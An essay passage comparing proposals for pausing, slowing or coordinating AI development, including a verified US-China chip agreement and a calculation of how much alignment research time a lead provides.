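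Lifland would also pause first, but with a plan to resume. The United States would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. There is now some public pressure for an agreement. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a campaign that demands an international deal to slow down AI.

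*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause probably can't work and would be harmful if it did. A body powerful enough to enforce a pause everywhere might become a permanent global tyranny. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move AI development into secret military projects. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended.

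Some of these problems are hard to solve together. To prevent a sudden jump after a long halt, governments would probably have to restrict research on better chips as well as on AI, and more restrictions require more enforcement. A short pause needs much less control but leaves less time for safety research.

Grace thinks people worry far too much about overregulating AI, because too little regulation would do vastly more harm. This is convincing if overregulation only causes delay, but less so if it leads to tyranny, which could be as permanent as extinction. However, an unrestrained race could also end with one company or government in control of everything, so the fear of concentrated power doesn't clearly favor either side.

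### Between racing and stopping

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they have. Amodei proposes three steps: placing evaluators inside each company, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to expect the first two steps to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably essential.

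Plan A starts with that agreement. Astral Codex Ten explains that China might accept because it shares some of the same fears and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither country would have to trust the other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would find existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, then move them to sites that both sides could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

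From the early 2030s, both countries would raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs as able as the best human experts and spend years using them for alignment and other research. Around 2040, if people were very sure the AIs were aligned, the AIs would take control of a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, while people kept making ordinary policy. Superintelligence could come soon after, or much later if the AIs advised waiting.

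The plan has a deadline because agreements break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. The hidden 1.5% of chips might also be enough to start very rapid AI progress in secret, although the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to train on equipment that inspectors couldn't find.

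The weakest point may be the United States rather than China, because an enforced tie requires the country that is ahead to give up its lead, which is also why it appeals to the country that is behind. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the American government makes only good decisions.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, sees safety as depending on restraint, progress in making AI safe, and the ability to judge how risky it is. These can partly replace one another, so a civilisation that makes faster progress on safety needs less restraint. Carlsmith most wants society to be able to slow down if the evidence shows that it must, but is fairly pessimistic overall, though more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint. AI companies, in Carlsmith's view, should have to prove safety at least as thoroughly as the nuclear power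 and commercial aviation industries do. Westover replies that nobody yet knows how to prove a dangerous model safe, even in theory. Carlsmith also disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety work to campaign for restraint, because even a long pause achieves little if nobody uses it to learn how to make AI safe.

Irving expects superintelligence in two or three years and wants governments to slow AI development now. Irving describes three levels of action in the interview with Reed. Any government can work alone on defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments could also impose a pause of at least a few months just before companies train a very dangerous model, to give them time to use safer methods that are two to ten times slower. The most ambitious step is a treaty for a longer slowdown. Irving thinks governments should attempt all three, and that persuading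 fewer than ten company and political leaders might be enough. But a slowdown is harder than this suggests, because those leaders also answer to investors and voters, and one refusal could lead the others to back out.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) prioritise institutions over the speed of AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how soon AI transforms society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Building resilience is the easiest advice for everyone to accept, because measures such as better defences against cyberattacks would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. But resilience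 would protect much less well against a misaligned superintelligence, so the advice is sufficient only if such a system is far off or never comes.

| Proposal | What to do now | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Move quickly towards capable AI | After a short pause before full deployment |
| Amodei | Keep building, but more slowly | When safety work has kept up |
| Plan A | Negotiate a slowdown that both sides can verify | In steps, with a long stop at the level of top human experts |
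| Lifland | Pause research on capability and negotiate | When people know how to build dangerous AI safely, or if negotiations fail |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Ban advanced AI worldwide | After what would presumably be a very long delay |

### Which facts divide the camps?

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much future generations matter. Much of it is about four facts, which a simple calculation brings together. If people would need a certain number of years to solve alignment, and AI speeds up that work,

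time needed = years of human research ÷ speed-up from AI

A company that is six months ahead of its competitors, for example, can use some of that lead as time for caution. Governments can also create this time through an agreement.

| Human research needed | Speed-up from AI | Time needed | Is a six-month lead enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 times | 6 months | Only just |
| 5 years | 3 times | 20 months | No |
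| 25 years | 100 times | 3 months | Yes |
| 25 years | 10 times | 2.5 years | No |
| 25 years | 3 times | More than 8 years | No |

The difficulty of alignment is the most important of these facts and the hardest to determine. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost certain disaster without a much longer delay. Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Experiments on current models can narrow this disagreement but can't settle it, because people disagree about whether the results will hold for superhuman models.

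Bostrom and Amodei both estimate that the leading AI companies are at most a few months ahead of each other. The American lead over China is harder to measure. If it depends mainly on computing power, as Parrack argues, the United States can slow down for longer without losing it.

Verifying an agreement is largely an engineering problem, so whether countries can do it may be the easiest question to answer in advance. Governments could build the monitoring equipment, hide some chips and see whether inspectors find them. If inspectors usually do, the fear that China would cheat becomes a much weaker reason to race, although China could still refuse to sign.

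How much AI speeds up safety research matters as much as how hard alignment is, since halving the speed-up lengthens the research as much as doubling the work. Researchers have good evidence that AI helps with problems where progress can be scored, but little evidence that it helps with problems that people have to judge. If the speed-up is large for both kinds, a few months' pause at the right time might be enough, as Bostrom hopes. If it is large only for the first kind, the pace of human judgment will limit the whole project, which will then take years longer than any company's lead.
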